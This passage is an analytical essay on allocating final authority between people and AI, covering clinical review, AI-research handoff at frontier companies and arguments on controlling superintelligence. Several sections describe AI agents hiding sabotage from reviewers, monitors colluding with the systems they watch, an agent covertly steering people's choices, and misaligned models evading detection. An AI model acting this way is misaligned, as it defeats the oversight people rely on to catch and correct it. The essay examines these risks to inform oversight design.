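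Whenever any of the four models gave up the first move, it also recommended a direction. The players could ignore the recommendation, but they had good reason to follow it because they saw only the part of the maze around them. So even when a person makes the move, the machine can decide who moves and, in effect, where.

A system that defers uncertain cases to a person also holds what Sheridan called allocation authority, since it determines which cases the person decides. If the machine classifies a melanoma as harmless with high confidence, the dermatologist never sees that case. A clinic could send the dermatologist a random sample of the cases the machine keeps, which would take some time but would show whether the machine's confidence was justified.

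### Arguments over the last word

The dispute over who should have final authority is only partly about accuracy. Some philosophers who have studied complacency think that in high-stakes decisions, the dangerous kind of machine is one that is reliable but no better than a good professional, because people stop checking it while it still makes mistakes they could have caught. With some exceptions, they would let a machine make such a decision, or part of one, only if it is clearly better at it than people are. People would then keep the parts they do best and not interfere with the machine's part.

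New Zealand's public accident insurer, which handles about two million claims a year, designed a system in 2018 that fits this view. The software could accept simple claims, such as one for stitching a cut, but it couldn't decline any. Staff decided every claim it didn't accept. Wrongly refusing an injured person can do much more harm than wrongly paying for a few stitches, which supports this design.

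The best reply to the strict view is that complacency alone can't make a machine worse than the people it replaces. If physicians err in 10 percent of cases and the computer in 8 percent, physicians who approve everything it recommends still make fewer errors than before. By this reasoning, the computer has to be only slightly better than people. A safety margin still makes sense, because machines may do worse on a real ward than in tests and one fault can affect every patient at once. But the size of the margin then depends on how good the tests are.

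In *Epistemic Deference to AI*, Lange (2025) takes a more permissive view of when it is rational to believe what an AI concludes. He starts from preemptionism, the view that if an authority is reliably better than you at some kind of question, its answer should replace your own reasons, because mixing in your weaker judgement will on average make you less accurate. Lange thinks this goes too far for AI. A physician who drops all their own reasons for an unexplained answer is left with no understanding of the case, and may wrongly assume that the AI has already considered everything the physician knows.

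In Lange's alternative, the physician treats the AI's answer as a strong reason and adds it to the others. The physician defers to the AI by default but declines to defer, or reconsiders, in four situations: the question is outside the area where the AI has been validated, there is evidence of bias or repeated errors, a comparably reliable person or AI disagrees, or the physician has a reason that the AI plausibly didn't consider. A person therefore still decides whether an exception applies.

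The last of these exceptions is the difficult one, because a physician nearly always knows something the computer doesn't. If the computer errs in 2 percent of cases, it is right 49 times as often as it is wrong. When there are two options and either mistake would be equally harmful, an override is justified only if the physician's reason is more than 49 times as likely to come up when the computer is wrong as when it is right. For the reviewer with *d* = .60 and *f* = .03, the ratio is only 20. A mistyped body weight could easily pass this test, but a feeling that the patient looks unwell probably wouldn't. Lange's account would be safer with a short list of acceptable reasons, drawn from past overrides that proved right.

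Afroogh, Varshney and D'Cruz (2025), in *A Task-Driven Human-AI Collaboration*, recommend keeping people in charge of high-risk work even when the machine is better on average, since people may prevent rare errors with very serious consequences. The break-even formula supports this if reviewers catch enough of those errors. If such an error does 1,000 times as much harm as a spoiled answer, and the reviewer catches 60 percent of these errors, review is worthwhile even if they occur only once in 20,000 cases. But people are bad at watching for rare events. If the reviewer catches only 1 percent, the errors have to occur about once in 330 cases to justify review. Afroogh and colleagues also note that faulty AI can mislead clinicians at every level of expertise, which weakens their case, since a misled clinician won't catch the error.

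Accountability is another reason to keep a person in charge. A patient harmed by a wrong dose can demand an explanation from a physician, and a court or employer can hold the physician responsible. But a physician who can't tell when the computer is wrong takes the blame without much control. It seems fairer to hold the hospital responsible, because it chose the computer, could have tested it and can stop using it.

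Legitimacy is harder to transfer to software that an institution chooses. A criminal sentence, for example, also expresses public condemnation, and some legal scholars argue that it loses part of this meaning when an algorithm helps to choose it, however accurate the algorithm is. Having a judge sign whatever the software recommends doesn't answer this objection. Anyone who keeps human authority for such reasons should also say how many wrong decisions this adds. At an error rate of 2 percent, the reviewer in the table above adds about 17 per 1,000. That may be acceptable in a courtroom, but it is much harder to defend in intensive care.

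The machine can also check the person, reversing the usual arrangement. *Who is controlling whom?* (Christen, Burri and colleagues, 2023) examines the ethics of AI that controls people in policing, disaster relief and armed conflict, where people must often decide under stress with little information. Fitts and his co-authors had already proposed a modest version of such checking for air traffic control.

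Much of this disagreement is easier to manage if a hospital separates authority over individual cases from authority over the system. The computer could make the final decision on a routine dose, while people set its limits, audit its results and decide whether to keep using it. This keeps the computer's accuracy on routine cases and leaves somebody responsible, but it works only while people can still judge the system as a whole.

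### Handing over AI research

Companies that develop advanced AI are giving AI agents more of the work of building the next generation of AI, including some of the checking. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from Apollo Research, calls this process "handoff" and divides it into doing the work, reviewing it and making decisions.

Anthropic reports that its model Claude writes more than 90 percent of the code the company now adds to its software. Claude also "leads" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1 percent in February 2026. "Leads" means that agents do most of a task from a broad request while people supervise, correct and approve the work.

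Review is also passing from people to machines. On Anthropic's most-used internal platform, AI monitors flag about 100,000 records of agent activity a week, and people read about 50 of them. The monitors flag only one or two records in every thousand, so people read between one in a million and one in two million of all records.

Decision-making has shifted to machines the least. People still set the broad direction of research, and senior staff still approve the most consequential steps, such as deploying a new model. The summary of the Apollo report states that companies are increasingly handing off safety assessments and deployment decisions, but the evidence in the body of the report doesn't fully support that claim. The report does describe an Anthropic project in which agents designed every experiment and people contributed little besides the direction.

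People work more slowly than the agents, so the steps they keep take up a larger share of the total time as the other steps speed up. Anthropic reports that Claude's sessions spend around 80 percent of their time waiting for human input. A company that keeps people in these steps could fall behind a competitor that removes them. Pistillo and colleagues define handoff as complete when agents develop their successors without any human direction, execution, review or authorisation. They write that the companies expect to reach this point in 2027 or 2028.

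The companies haven't shown that oversight works, though the tiny share of records that people read doesn't show that it fails, because good monitors could be passing on the right 50. Apollo Research has planted faults in agents' work to test some of the AI monitors, but nobody has published a similar test of the people who review what the monitors pass on. Pistillo and colleagues want companies to measure how many planted faults get past both. They also want companies to list the decisions they will never delegate, and to report how often people reject deliberately flawed proposals for those decisions. In 86 percent of cases in one recent trial that they cite, people chose the option that their AI agent had secret instructions to favour.

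The break-even formula is less help here than on the ward. In the formula, *d*, the share of errors that reviewers catch, depends only on the reviewers. But a misaligned agent, one that pursues goals its developers didn't intend, might hide its sabotage where reviewers are least likely to find it, which would make *d* lowest for the errors that matter most. Intervention can also be slow. In an incident at OpenAI, a monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but stopping the run took another two and a half hours.

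### Would superintelligence absorb power?

In *Control Inversion* (2025), the physicist Anthony Aguirre argues that people could not control superintelligent AI agents, meaning ones far more capable than any person or organisation. Unlike tools, which give power to their users, these agents would take power away from the people who built them. Winning the race to build one would therefore only determine which company or country released it.

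Aguirre defines meaningful human control as five abilities: understanding the system, changing its goals, setting limits on its behaviour, overriding its decisions and shutting it down in an emergency. He gives three arguments that people would lose these abilities. First, control puts people in conflict with a system that would be faster and better at strategy. Second, even a system that shared human goals perfectly would think too fast and in ways too complex for people to have much meaningful control over it. Third, competition pushes companies to delegate more and to build weaker controls than they could.

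He illustrates the difference in speed with a chief executive who experiences time at one-fiftieth of the company's rate. While the executive lives through a week, the company goes through almost a year. By the time the executive has read a report and replied, the staff have long since had to decide without an answer. The executive still has the formal right to issue orders, but most of them address conditions that no longer exist.

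One objection is that Aguirre assumes too much conflict. The essay *What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do* draws on evolutionary biology and game theory to argue that powerful agents with different goals often cooperate or keep out of each other's way, and that even a misaligned AI would be unlikely to subjugate or destroy humanity. If that is right, the outcome may be less terrible than many people fear. But humans still wouldn't be in control, since a system that cooperates because cooperation serves its goals can stop when that changes.

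A more serious objection is that people may not need control over a system whose goals reliably match their own. Aguirre's executive could do very well with honest, capable staff who shared the executive's aims. In Aghion and Tirole's model, too, a superior who hardly ever knows enough to decide loses little if α, the agreement between the superior's and subordinate's preferences, is close to 1. Aguirre's argument about speed shows only that the executive isn't in control, which may not leave the executive worse off.

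This objection succeeds only if people can tell that α is close to 1 and will stay there, which they currently can't do reliably. Pistillo and colleagues report that standard tests recently failed to distinguish ordinary models from ones that researchers had trained to be misaligned. People could use other AI systems to monitor the superintelligent ones at matching speed, but the monitors might have the same blind spots or collude with the systems they watch. Aguirre's case is therefore more convincing as a warning against building something nobody can check than as a proof that control is impossible.

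He accepts that developers could, in principle, keep control by building systems whose safety they had proved mathematically and extending their abilities gradually, although he thinks this would require companies to reverse nearly all of their current priorities. In an earlier essay, *Keep the Future Human*, he proposes stopping short of superintelligence and building "Tool AI", which can be extremely capable as long as it doesn't combine high autonomy, broad generality and superhuman intelligence. A system that diagnosed sepsis better than any physician could qualify, even if it had the last word on the diagnosis, because it would do one narrow job and the hospital could still switch it off.
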